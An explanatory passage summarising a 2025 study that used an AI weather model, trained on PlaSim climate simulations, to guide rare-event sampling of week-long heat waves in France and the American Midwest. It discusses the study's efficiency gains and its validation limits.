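A learned model that is wrong about extremes can still help estimate them if a physics-based simulator generates the events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* to study week-long heat waves in France and the American Midwest. They trained an AI weather model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. They started 400 PlaSim simulations in early July and applied a form of splitting, using the AI model's forecasts of extreme heat in August as the score.

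Estimates from 400 guided simulations agreed with those from 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heat wave in the Midwest, the guided method was more than 100 times as efficient. For the rarest events in France, it reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 25. These figures overstate the gains if the AI model is used for only one estimate, because its training data cover more than twice as much simulated time as the 400 guided simulations.

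On its own, the AI model gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur about once a decade, but when used as a score, it only had to identify which simulations were more likely to produce a heat wave.

The current temperature was a much worse score. With it, the same algorithm found no heat waves more intense than those expected about once a century, which falsely suggested an upper limit on their intensity. In PlaSim, a hot day in July is a poor predictor of an extreme week in August, so treating it as a near-miss is misleading.

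Lancelin and colleagues do not test how well PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones. Temperature records could check PlaSim's estimates for events that occur every few decades, but no record is long enough to check its estimate for a heat wave expected once in 10,000 years.
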